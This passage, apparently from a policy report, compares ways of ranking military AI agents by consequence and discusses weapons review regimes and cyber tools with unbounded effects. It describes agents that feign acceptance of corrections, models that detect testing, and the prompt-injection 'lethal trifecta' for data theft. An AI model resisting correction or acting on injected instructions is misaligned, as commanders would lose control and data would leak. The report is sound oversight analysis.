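Each service also has boards that review weapons independently of the programs that built them. The Navy created its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after an electrical surge fired a rocket across the flight deck of the aircraft carrier *Forrestal* in July 1967, starting a fire that killed 134 sailors. The board has a software panel. The Air Force has a Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board, and the Army has a board for fuzes.

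Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up these safety reviews for weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (ExecutiveGov) reports that a service may not repeat a review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must also issue interim or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. In November, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version. The rule against repeated reviews is sensible for a gun that two services buy, but it would be much harder to apply to an AI model, because engineers often can't tell whether an update is a material change until they have tested the system again.

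The rules on storing weapons grade a different danger, theft. They sort sensitive conventional arms, ammunition and explosives into four categories, using scores for usefulness to a thief, the casualties or damage the item can cause, adaptability and portability. Shoulder-fired missiles that are ready to launch, such as the Stinger, are in the top category. Automatic rifles are in the second and pistols in the fourth. A howitzer can do far more damage than a Stinger, but a thief can't carry it away. The categories show that a consequence ranking can include how easily the wrong person could get hold of something. For an agent, that would mean its accounts and passwords as well as the agent itself.

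### Which autonomous weapons need senior review

None of these regimes addresses whether a machine should choose its own targets. That question falls under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. The department first issued the directive in 2012, and Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted that version, describes the 2023 edition as its first major update.

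The directive requires all weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing, and system safety in accordance with Military Standard 882E, so the standard's grading of control and severity applies to these weapons too. Certain autonomous weapons also need senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

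Before development, reviewers verify that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise break off or ask the operator. They check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. Before fielding, they want results from tests under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They also require monitoring in place to detect changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs or use.

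Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, though they still go through the ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, by striking materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels by striking materiel;
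- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which could include a jammer.

A particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific group", but "any tank of this model" isn't. So if an operator sends a missile to attack the column on a certain road, the missile is semi-autonomous, but if the operator sends it to find and attack any tank of a certain type, it is autonomous and needs the review.

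The size of the harm therefore doesn't decide who reviews a weapon. A small drone that hunts for trucks by itself needs senior review, while a 2,000-pound bomb that a crew drops on a building they have chosen does not. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce unintended engagements, and a machine that selects targets can make an unintended choice with a small warhead as easily as with a large one. The office can't use the senior-review requirement as a consequence tier, because that requirement doesn't sort weapons by how much harm they can do.

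The office could use two of the directive's rules almost unchanged. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. Combatant commanders need approval to use a weapon outside its exemption. These rules treat a change of use as seriously as a change of equipment, as a list of deployments would have to.

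When the new edition of the directive came out, Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and that some of the directive's terms are unclear. It also cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review since it began in 2012. An official told a briefing in January 2023 that he couldn't comment on individual systems. In October, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that, after months of questions, the department still wouldn't say whether it had reviewed any.

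This leaves outsiders guessing how strict the process is. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 edition, called it "incredibly rigorous". Breaking Defense found experts who thought the 2023 edition had mainly turned a vague process into one that program managers could follow, with a flow chart and a working group to advise them. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the outlet that he thought the new edition was meant to give program managers a green light. Both descriptions could be true, because a review can be demanding even if few weapons ever enter it.

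### The missing revision and the new targeting doctrine

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broad order on AI in national security. One paragraph gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revision by early December, though it may have finished one without releasing it. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version.

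Lawyers and analysts have disagreed about how much should change. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The memorandum gives little guidance on this. It asks for an update to ensure the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", and "AI systems" is a wider term than "weapon systems". Drafters could use that wording to cover agents that advise on targets, but the memorandum does not require it.

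In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to strike. Bloomberg News obtained the text, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried its report in June. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and describes an expected shift to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

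The doctrine also warns that commanders remain responsible for the effects of strikes and for following the law of war, and that they should avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any. None of this changes Directive 3000.09, and the chapter about the future doesn't order the fielding of any system.

When Bloomberg asked about the changes, a Pentagon official said the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it. The CSIS article noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy, and the 2023 edition didn't add it.

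The safety matrix is stricter about the proposed shift than the doctrine is. When AI initiates a strike and a person only monitors, the software's control is at least semi-autonomous, and any strike that could kill the wrong person puts it at index 1. The program would then need a full analysis of the code as well as the design, even if the monitor is attentive.

The number of weapons near the threshold for review will probably grow soon. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department wants a new command for drones and robots to start operating by 1 October 2027, with a mission to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. Three officials can carefully review a few autonomous weapons a year, but reviewing dozens with the same care would take more staff or a narrower definition of what needs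 review.

### Agents that never touch a weapon

Most agents on the office's list would fall outside all of these regimes. Fuze limits and arms-storage categories don't apply to a program that files supply orders. Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, and it also excludes unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told reporters in January 2023 that other policies already covered cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive (DefenseScoop, 2023).

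The safety standard applies more widely in principle, because it covers software and infrastructure as well as weapons. But it takes effect mainly through contracts that call for it. The clerk who builds a parts agent on GenAI.mil signs no such contract, and no safety engineer assesses what the agent could do. Yet if the agent orders the wrong brake parts and a mechanic fits them, somebody could die, and the agent would have contributed to a mishap classed as catastrophic under the standard.

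Agent Network, whose agents prepare targeting options for commanders, is a harder case. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with all the related equipment, materials, services and personnel needed for self-sufficiency. "Related equipment" could include the software that proposes targets. Even then, the system would be semi-autonomous as long as a commander chooses the targets, because the directive's definition allows software to find, prioritize and cue them. It would therefore not need senior review, whether or not it counts as part of a weapon system. If someone later connected its output directly to a launcher, the whole chain would become an autonomous weapon system and would need the review.

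A newer rule covers agents that write code, which the other rules miss. Since 8 September 2026, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions that matter for security or safety, and development teams must record the models and versions they used. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the instruction, which treats code from an AI tool as unverified input. A person must therefore check the work of an agent that edits a missile launcher's software, even though the agent never touches the missile. The rule doesn't apply to an agent that only reads documents and gives advice, because that agent produces no code.

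For those agents, the remaining safety rules are mostly the six non-binding tenets for responsible AI. Four of the ten officials in the GAO survey said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ. The division that is supposed to teach staff about the tenets was allowed to hire ten people from 2023 but had filled three posts by February 2026, and the GAO judged that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

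## Ranking agent permissions by consequence

No official scale exists for ranking AI agents by the harm they could do. The weapons safety standard doesn't distinguish one death from the loss of a city, and it rarely applies to agents that staff build for themselves. Researchers and government bodies have proposed other rankings, mostly in 2026. Almost none comes with test results, so an office has to judge them mainly by their reasoning.

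A consequence tier is a rank that officials give to a permission, or to a whole deployment, based on the worst harm it could plausibly cause. The tier determines how much assurance they demand before the agent runs. A supervisor's signature might be enough in the lowest tier, while an outside team might spend months examining an agent in the highest.

### Data sensitivity, autonomy and capability

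The military already ranks AI tools in other ways, and it is easy to mistake those rankings for a measure of consequence.

The Pentagon's impact levels rank data sensitivity. In 2026 the software company Salesforce announced that Missionforce, its platform for military AI agents, had cleared Impact Level 5, the same level that ChatGPT cleared for GenAI.mil. Military Times reports that the Army's Human Resources Command will use Missionforce agents to answer routine questions, and that an Air Force squadron uses the platform to help manage more than 84,000 vehicles worth $13.5 billion. The same authorization would cover an agent that explains a promotion policy and one that sends trucks to the wrong base. Data sensitivity is part of consequence, since a leak is one kind of harm, but it is a poor measure of the harm an agent could cause through its actions.

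Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person. An agent that sorts a headquarters' mail could run alone for weeks without hurting anyone, while one that proposes airstrikes may need a person's approval every time. Autonomy is also hard to define. Tan observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, despite the definition in Directive 3000.09.

Capability is a property of the model, and the same model can run both a battalion's parts agent and a targeting tool. Capability still matters indirectly, because a more capable model can find more ways to use whatever the agent can access.

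### Severity, reversibility, reach, speed and interruption

Consequences can be ranked by severity, but two agents with equally severe worst cases can still differ greatly in practice. Four other axes help explain the difference. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm, reach is how many people or systems one action affects, and speed is how soon the harm follows the action. The fourth is the chance that a person will notice and step in before the harm occurs.

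The battalion's agent scores low on nearly all of these. If it orders 400 fuel filters instead of 40, the mistake affects one battalion, the parts take days to arrive, and the clerk can cancel the order in the morning.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on handing tasks to AI systems, uses a longer list that includes criticality, reversibility, duration and monitoring. It classes drafting an email as reversible and sending it as irreversible, and calls for tighter limits on authority for irreversible tasks. The list also includes verifiability, meaning how hard it is to check that a task came out right. This is useful because it shows when a human could realistically interrupt. A clerk can compare an order with the stock count in a minute, but a commander can't recheck an assessment that combines radar, drone video and intercepted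 radio traffic in the few seconds before a launcher moves. The framework draws on theories of how human organizations delegate, and the paper includes no experiment showing that the axes predict harm.

The office also needs a way to combine the axes. Severity and reach can determine the size of the worst harm, and the remaining axes can show whether anyone could stop or undo it in time. This makes more sense than averaging, because an agent that scores 5 out of 5 for severity and 1 for everything else would average 1.8, which looks harmless.

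### Ranking actions, tools, missions or whole deployments

Officials could assign a tier to a single action (such as "file this order"), a tool, a mission or a whole deployment.

Ranking individual actions is the most precise option, and software can enforce it by requiring a person's approval before a risky step. But a reviewer who sees one step at a time may miss where the steps are heading, and one who must approve hundreds a day will soon approve them without reading.

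Tools are easier to list, but one tool often allows actions with very different consequences. A database connection, for example, may let an agent read a record, change it or delete the whole table. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a framework for personal assistants from the Chinese appliance maker Midea, argues that permission settings attached to individual tools are insufficient once an agent chooses its own path while running. In this framework, the software that runs the agent has checkpoints where the agent must get explicit authorization before high-risk operations. The product is civilian, but the argument applies equally to a military agent.

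Ranking by mission matches how commanders think, but agents with the same mission can hold very different permissions. A whole deployment includes everything that produces the harm, but it can change from week to week, as Army Cyber Command's agents do.

The practical answer is probably for the office to set the tier for the whole deployment and for the software to enforce limits on single actions inside it.

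*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a consultation with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers, who ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among measures for AI security, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI assets and better sharing of incident reports. Two of the firms behind the paper sell related services, which it discloses, and RAND had independent reviewers check it. The ranking reflects expert opinion about what to build and doesn't provide a working framework.

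### Working back from wrong answers

*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) describes a method that uses an AI system's mistakes to decide which affordances and permissions to remove. Officials test the system on questions that resemble its real job and collect the statistically significant errors. For each wrong answer, they list the affordances and permissions the agent would need to act on it. They then remove those it would need to act on the wrong answers but not on the right one.

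An invented question illustrates this. An agent at a US intelligence agency helps classify documents. It holds 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top secret briefing, and some lines have no classification markings. An analyst with only a secret clearance asks for a summary. The right answer is to suggest markings for the unmarked lines, leave those lines out of the summary, and tell the analyst that a person must confirm the markings. The wrong answers are to mark every unmarked line top secret, mark them all unclassified, or summarize them without marking them.

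The paper lists ten permissions that the wrong answers would plausibly use, and finds that the right answer doesn't need two of them: editing the notes to add markings and writing summaries from unmarked lines. Removing both permissions blocks all three wrong answers, and the agent can still do its job.

This is a sensible way to apply least privilege, the old security rule that a user or program should have only the access its task requires, but the evidence for the method is thin. The paper reports no tests on models, and it acknowledges that the method inherits the known faults of benchmarks, including gaps in coverage and models that can detect when they are being tested.

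Enforcement is harder than the example suggests, because the agent still has to read the unmarked lines to suggest markings for them. If the same agent then writes the summary, only its good conduct keeps the contents of those lines out, and good conduct is not a positive measure. A positive measure would use two agents, one that reads unmarked lines and reports only to a human classifier, and another that receives only marked lines and writes the summary.

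Removing permissions also doesn't help when right and wrong answers need the same permission. Suppose the test shows an agent four vehicles and asks which is a rocket launcher. Recommending a civilian truck takes the same permission as recommending the launcher, so for an agent like that, the office has to rely on accuracy, checks and time to decide.

### Permission levels for the Brazilian armed forces

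Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, grade agents by the kind of military work they support. Their plan, written at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology, covers the country's navy, army and air force and has four levels:

- **Administrative:** the agent has the most freedom to query non-sensitive data, such as logistics and financial records, but it produces only reports and analyses.
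- **Strategic:** it sees consolidated intelligence and high-level planning data, and produces analyses and scenarios. Generals and the defense ministry decide.
- **Operational:** it sees command data for a theater of war and proposes courses of action, which the operational commander must approve.
- **Tactical:** it may see live sensor data from a ship, aircraft or unit, and it gives immediate alerts and suggestions. A person directly controls anything that affects a weapon.

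At every level of the plan, the agent advises and a human acts. This is cautious, but it would exclude agents that have low-stakes jobs and permission to act, such as the American battalion's parts agent, which files orders by itself.

The levels also reflect an agent's place in the organization more than the harm it could cause. A theater-level agent that compares fuel stocks would face stricter approval than an administrative agent whose maintenance report decides which helicopters are fit to fly, even though a mistake by the second could kill a crew. The proposal is conceptual, with no prototype, but Braga and colleagues describe how they would test one in a simulated joint exercise. They would measure, among other things, how often injected instructions hijack the agent, how often people override it, and how long they take to approve its suggestions. The office would learn more from those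 results than from the level names.

### A budget for actions that can't be undone

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes the most mathematical scheme, the Agentic Military AI Governance Framework, which lists six ways commanders can lose control of an agent. For example, an agent may formally accept a correction but carry on much as before, or it may take a series of small authorized steps that together can't be undone.

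To deal with small steps, every tool call gets an irreversibility score between 0 and 1. The software adds up the scores as the agent works:

I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

ι(a) is the score of one action, and I(t) is the total after t actions. When the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must stop until a person authorizes it again. Groups of agents also share a budget, which can be smaller than the sum of their individual budgets.

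The framework also computes a control score, which is the lowest of six measurements: how well the agent's reading of an order matches the operator's intent, how much a correction changes its behavior, how far its beliefs differ from the operator's, the remaining budget, the time since the last check-in, and the share of agents in a group that respond and behave coherently. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 the commander checks more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4 it needs explicit authorization for each action, and below 0.2 it switches to a safe behavior that planners chose in advance.

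Sahoo works through an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. At minute 23 an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the supposed target. One drone acknowledges the order but shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time away from it, so the score drops to 0.58 and the drones lose permission for irreversible actions. Resetting that drone's beliefs brings the score back up, and it reaches 0.86 by minute 45.

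The numbers come from the scenario, not from a real drone, and they are not fully consistent. The target for corrections is 1 at the start but 0.6 when the drone resists. If it stayed at 1, the score at minute 28 would be 0.40, on the border of the level where each action needs approval. The budget is also misleading, because once an agent has used more than 40 percent of it, the control score is necessarily below 0.6 and the framework freezes the rest. An agent granted a budget of 5 can therefore use only about 2. Designers could fix both faults, but nobody has yet shown that the thresholds correspond to real losses of control.

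Taking the lowest measurement is a good choice all the same. An agent that understands orders perfectly and ignores corrections is not half controlled.

### Tiers of access to models

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Anyone may use the bottom tier, but the top tier is limited to vetted organizations, with identity checks and full logs.

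The highest result on any of four axes determines a system's tier. The axes are capability, autonomy, the consequence of failure in the field of use, and the system's declared purpose combined with evidence of its safety. Autonomy runs from 0, where the system only answers prompts, to 4, where it can acquire resources, launch further agents or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the top tier even if its capability alone wouldn't put it there.

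Toh and Jain count defense as a high-consequence field and place any system offered for operational use in such a field at least in the top tier. That would put the battalion's parts agent in the same tier as a strike planner. Their tiers may be reasonable for deciding who may obtain a model, which is their purpose, but they can't sort agents that are all military. The office could still borrow their autonomy scale and their preference for an independent body to assign tiers, since a unit that wants its agent in service quickly has a reason to choose a low one. The proposal is theoretical, and Toh and Jain report no trial of it.

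### Lists of prohibited and high-impact uses

Governments have mostly preferred lists to scores. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, with a framework that listed prohibited and "high-impact" uses. Prohibited uses included removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The framework also prohibited agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight. High-impact uses, such as identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military action, required minimum practices including risk assessments and realistic tests, although an agency's chief AI officer could grant waivers.

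A list is easy to apply and requires no calculation, but it sorts agents by job title. An agent described as "maintenance support" could have write access to a launcher's software, and the description wouldn't reveal it.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, EPIC, a Washington privacy group, correctly objects that the new memorandum's text contains no comparable framework. The memorandum requires all AI in the national security enterprise to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and does not distinguish between a form-filling agent and a targeting agent.

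The White House gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems. The policy should be as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, the guidance for civilian agencies, which has a category of high-impact AI for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The new policy could therefore bring back a two-level ranking, though the memorandum doesn't require one. Ending the 2024 prohibition doesn't allow an agent to launch a nuclear weapon without competent authority, because the second surety standard still forbids it.

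Britain seems to come closer to a true tiering rule. Under JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, projects assessed as riskier appear to need more senior approval. However, the directive grades whole projects, and one project can contain many agents with different permissions.

The Pentagon's September 2026 rule on AI-generated code, *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026), is narrower than any of these. At minimum, it requires human approval of security- or safety-critical changes, and a component may demand more. This sorts changes into two tiers of consequence, based on what the changed software does. A change to a launcher's firing logic gets more scrutiny than a change to a cafeteria menu, whether a sergeant's agent or a contractor's agent makes it.

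The instruction also requires components to determine the risk of each AI-enabled capability in its specific use, set measurable benchmarks, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring afterwards. It does not specify how high the benchmarks should be for a given risk. It also excludes software funded as research or prototypes until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. It is unclear whether an agent that runs existing commands on a weapon network, without writing new code, would trigger the human review.

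### When harmless permissions combine

The main difficulty for all of these schemes is chaining, in which permissions that are harmless one by one produce harm together.

Suppose the battalion's agent can read the movement schedule and add notes to supply orders. Reading the schedule does no harm while the contents stay inside the agent, and notes to a parts vendor are routine. But if the agent explains an urgent order by writing that the trucks leave for a named port on Thursday, it has disclosed the battalion's movements to a commercial company. This can happen without bad intentions, and without any mistake the vendor would recognize.

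In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison described a common dangerous combination of agent capabilities as the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An attacker who plants instructions in the untrusted text can then use the agent to steal the data. Later that year, Meta turned the idea into a design rule that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three similar properties. Developers can apply the rule without estimating probabilities, but someone has to know exactly what the agent can reach.

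Chains can also run through several agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third, each may carry out a request that seems acceptable by itself, and a small misunderstanding can be passed down the chain. Assigning a tier to each agent separately would miss these risks.

Sahoo's budget helps with harm that accumulates, such as a thousand small orders that empty a depot. It is much weaker against harm that comes from combining actions, because each action alone, such as reading a file or sending a routine note, would score close to zero.

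A deployment's tier must therefore be set by the worst result that its permissions and affordances can produce together. It can never be lower than the tier of its most dangerous single permission, and it may be much higher. Checking every combination by hand is impractical, since the ten permissions in the classification example make 1,023 possible combinations, even before counting different orders of steps.

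Starting from the harm is easier. Reviewers can list the few outcomes they must prevent, such as a leaked war plan or a strike on the wrong building, and ask which chain of permissions would lead to each. The four nuclear surety standards take this approach by specifying forbidden outcomes and leaving engineers to work out how each could happen.

None of the agent schemes above builds on nuclear surety. The closest is The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It argues that standards which work for "our most consequential strategic assets" should be the baseline for approving frontier models in mission-critical roles, but the standard it refers to is Directive 3000.09, not the surety program. Applying surety to agents goes further than any of these proposals, and the office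 would have to defend it on its merits.

### Whether every general agent ends up in the top tier

Critics of this rule could object that a general agent with a web browser, a command line and access to shared files can reach almost anything, so its worst reachable result is always terrible. Every useful agent would then land in the top tier, and the ranking would not distinguish between them.

An agent's reach depends on its deployment. The parts agent may run on a model that could plan an attack on a power grid, but if its account opens only the supply system and its network connects to nothing else, it can't reach the grid. Removing access to a folder the agent doesn't need takes little effort and can lower its tier.

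The Cipher Brief's article suggests another approach, in which general models coordinate the workflow while narrow agents or plain software functions, each tested and approved for its one function, do the work. The army already buys fuzes and launchers as separate approved parts. Approving functions separately would considerably reduce review work, because an approved function for looking up part numbers could serve hundreds of agents. But a general coordinator can call approved functions in an order that nobody approved. In the battalion's case, "read schedule" and "send note" would each pass review on its own. Someone still has to review the set of functions that one coordinator may call, and a checkpoint like the one in SemaClaw would have to stop the coordinator before the dangerous step.

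The reply is right about some agents. If an agent has a command line on a network with weapons attached, it belongs in the top tier, and the burden of approval gives its owner a reason to narrow the agent's access. The reply is strongest where reviewers can't establish what an agent can reach. A skilled agent may find a flaw in the network that nobody had listed as an affordance, and agents built for offensive cyber work do this on purpose.

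The rule needs a limit, because almost any action, even ordering a brake part, can lead to a death through a long enough chain of events. That limit could be modeled on the Air Force's rule that no two independent human errors may be enough to launch a nuclear weapon. Reviewers could assume that the agent does the worst its access allows and that one independent safeguard also fails, but disregard outcomes that require a second safeguard to fail. A wrong brake part reaches the road only if the mechanic and the inspector both miss it, so it wouldn't raise the parts agent's tier.

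### Four deployments compared

Four tiers are enough to show how this works:

1. Losses that a unit can make good, such as wasted money or idle trucks.
2. Lasting damage with no short path to deaths, such as a secret in enemy hands.
3. Deaths from one wrong action, or the loss of one weapon.
4. Deaths on a large scale, or the loss of many weapons at once.

The four deployments below are hypothetical, and the tiers are judgments that another reviewer might dispute.

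| Deployment | Worst result with one safeguard failing | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | Time to step in | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply orders | The agent files bad orders and the clerk misses them | Mostly, by returning parts | One battalion | Up to a day | 1 |
| Intelligence summaries | A summary gives secrets to a reader without clearance | No | Everyone who receives it | None once someone reads it | 2 |
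| Strike recommendations | The agent marks a civilian truck as a launcher and the commander approves | No | One strike, or many if commanders share the agent | Seconds | 3 |
| Software patching on weapon networks | A reviewer passes a faulty patch and the launchers stop working | The patch, yes; a lost battle, no | Every launcher on the network | Minutes | 4 |

Ranking the agents by consequence reverses much of the order that autonomy or data sensitivity would give. A ranking by autonomy would put the supply agent near the top, because it acts overnight with nobody watching, and the strike agent near the bottom, because it never acts alone. A ranking by data sensitivity might put the summary agent first.

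Small changes in a deployment can move it to a different tier. The supply agent rises to tier 2 if it can open the movement schedule. The summary agent rises to tier 3 if a targeting team starts to treat its summaries as the main evidence for a strike, and this change would not appear in the agent's settings.

The strike agent's tier depends on how much protection the commander's approval gives. With one commander and time to check other sources, tier 3 seems right. If several commands use the same agent, a single false picture could lead them all to approve bad strikes in the same hour. Their approvals would look like separate safeguards but would all depend on that picture, so tier 4 would be more accurate. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike is now a weapon system in its own right. The strike agent only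 recommends, but if commanders approve nearly everything in seconds, there would be little practical difference.

The patching agent is the easiest to underrate because its job sounds like maintenance, it never proposes a target, and the September software rule already requires a human to review its work. Under the one-failure assumption, that review doesn't lower the agent's tier, because a subtle fault that one engineer missed would still spread to every launcher. A second, separate safeguard would lower it. If each launcher accepted only patches signed by a second team, and that team tested each patch on one launcher before releasing it to the rest, a bad patch would disable only one weapon and the agent would drop to tier 3.

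## Cyber tools whose effects are hard to bound

Reviewers can lower the patching agent's tier because they know how many launchers it serves and can test each patch on one launcher first. But an agent that attacks an enemy's network works on other people's machines. The attackers have no full list of those machines, or of the hospitals, ports and banks that depend on them, so reviewers may be unable to identify the worst result the agent could cause.

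An effect is bounded if officials can confidently state its maximum extent before they act. Unlike most bombs, many cyber tools don't have bounded effects.

### Why a bomb has a radius

The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight, so eight times as much explosive only doubles the distance. Tests also show how far the fragments fly. A planner can therefore draw a circle around the aim point and count the buildings inside it. The bomb may miss or start a fire that spreads, but the explosion destroys it, so it can't move on to a second building.

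A self-spreading program has no fixed radius of effect. Suppose each infected computer infects *r* others on average. If *r* is 0.9, an outbreak that starts on one computer dies out after reaching about 10. If *r* is 1.1, it reaches about 1,300 computers in 50 rounds and keeps growing until it runs short of vulnerable machines. The attacker doesn't control *r*, because it depends on how thousands of other people have connected and updated their computers.

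Even a program that stays on one machine can cause harm elsewhere, because other systems may depend on that machine. If an attacker disables the mail server of an enemy's foreign ministry, the health ministry may lose its mail too, because the two shared a server without any outsider knowing. A damaged server can do more harm than a destroyed one, because connected systems often have a procedure for a lost connection but may keep working with corrupted data without detecting the corruption.

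Military and civilian users run much of the same software, so a tool that exploits a flaw in an air-defense headquarters' software may work equally well against a hospital. Other people can also reuse the tool. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly built. Within three months, the destructive worms WannaCry and NotPetya had used it.

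Some cyber tools take effect only after a delay. A program called Shamoon sat in the network of the oil company Saudi Aramco until 11:08 a.m. on 15 August 2012, when it began wiping disks. Militaries can plant a tool in peacetime and trigger it years later, when the target may use different equipment and serve different people.

The National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* compares cyberattacks with bombings. A cyberattack's indirect effects usually matter more than its direct ones, while a bomb's direct effects usually matter most. A successful cyberattack also usually requires more intelligence than a bombing. Victims can often reverse a cyberattack's direct effects quickly, but they have to rebuild a bombed building.

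### Stuxnet spread widely and NotPetya did wide damage

Security researchers found the Stuxnet worm in 2010, and by late September the security company Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, most in Iran but some in Indonesia, India and the United States. The only known destruction was at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where Stuxnet made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds and probably broke about 1,000 of them. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted responsibility.

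Stuxnet's harm was narrow because it released its destructive part only when it found the particular industrial equipment its designers expected at Natanz. On other computers it mostly copied itself, and it was programmed to stop spreading in June 2012.

The NotPetya worm began spreading on 27 June 2017 from companies that used a Ukrainian accounting program. It made infected computers unusable, with no check for a particular target. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and the drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx also lost heavily. Estimates commonly put total losses near $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, which was probably aiming at Ukraine, but the worm also hit Russian companies.

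In an early count, Microsoft found fewer than 20,000 machines infected with NotPetya. That count was probably too low, but NotPetya may still have infected no more computers than Stuxnet did, and it cost vastly more. The number of systems a tool enters is therefore a poor guide to harm unless reviewers also know what the tool does once inside.

A cyber tool that spreads widely can reveal how it works to outsiders, even if it damages few systems. Stuxnet's spread gave researchers around the world copies to study, and they published how it worked.

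### Conditions for a discriminating cyber weapon

Computer security researchers Steven Bellovin and Susan Landau and cyber policy scholar Herbert Lin have argued that cyber weapons aren't inherently indiscriminate. They consider a cyber weapon discriminating if it can be directed against explicitly designated targets and, when used on one, minimizes significant harm to everything the attacker hasn't designated.

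To meet the first condition, the attacker needs enough detail to tell the target from every other machine. A network address may get the weapon to the right place, but it must then check its surroundings against what the attacker expected, as Stuxnet did. Component serial numbers would be nearly ideal evidence for this check. The weapon must also spread without causing serious disruption, since even an otherwise harmless worm can clog networks.

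The second condition is harder because it concerns machines the weapon never enters. Attackers need to know which systems rely on the target, and they may have to break in first to find out. During the attack, they can watch for trouble only in systems they already know are connected to the target.

Bellovin, Landau and Lin also consider how to keep others from reusing a cyber weapon. The attacker can encrypt it so that it is readable only on the target's machines, or reveal the flaw it exploited after the attack so that everyone can repair it. Revealing the flaw also gives up the chance to use it again.

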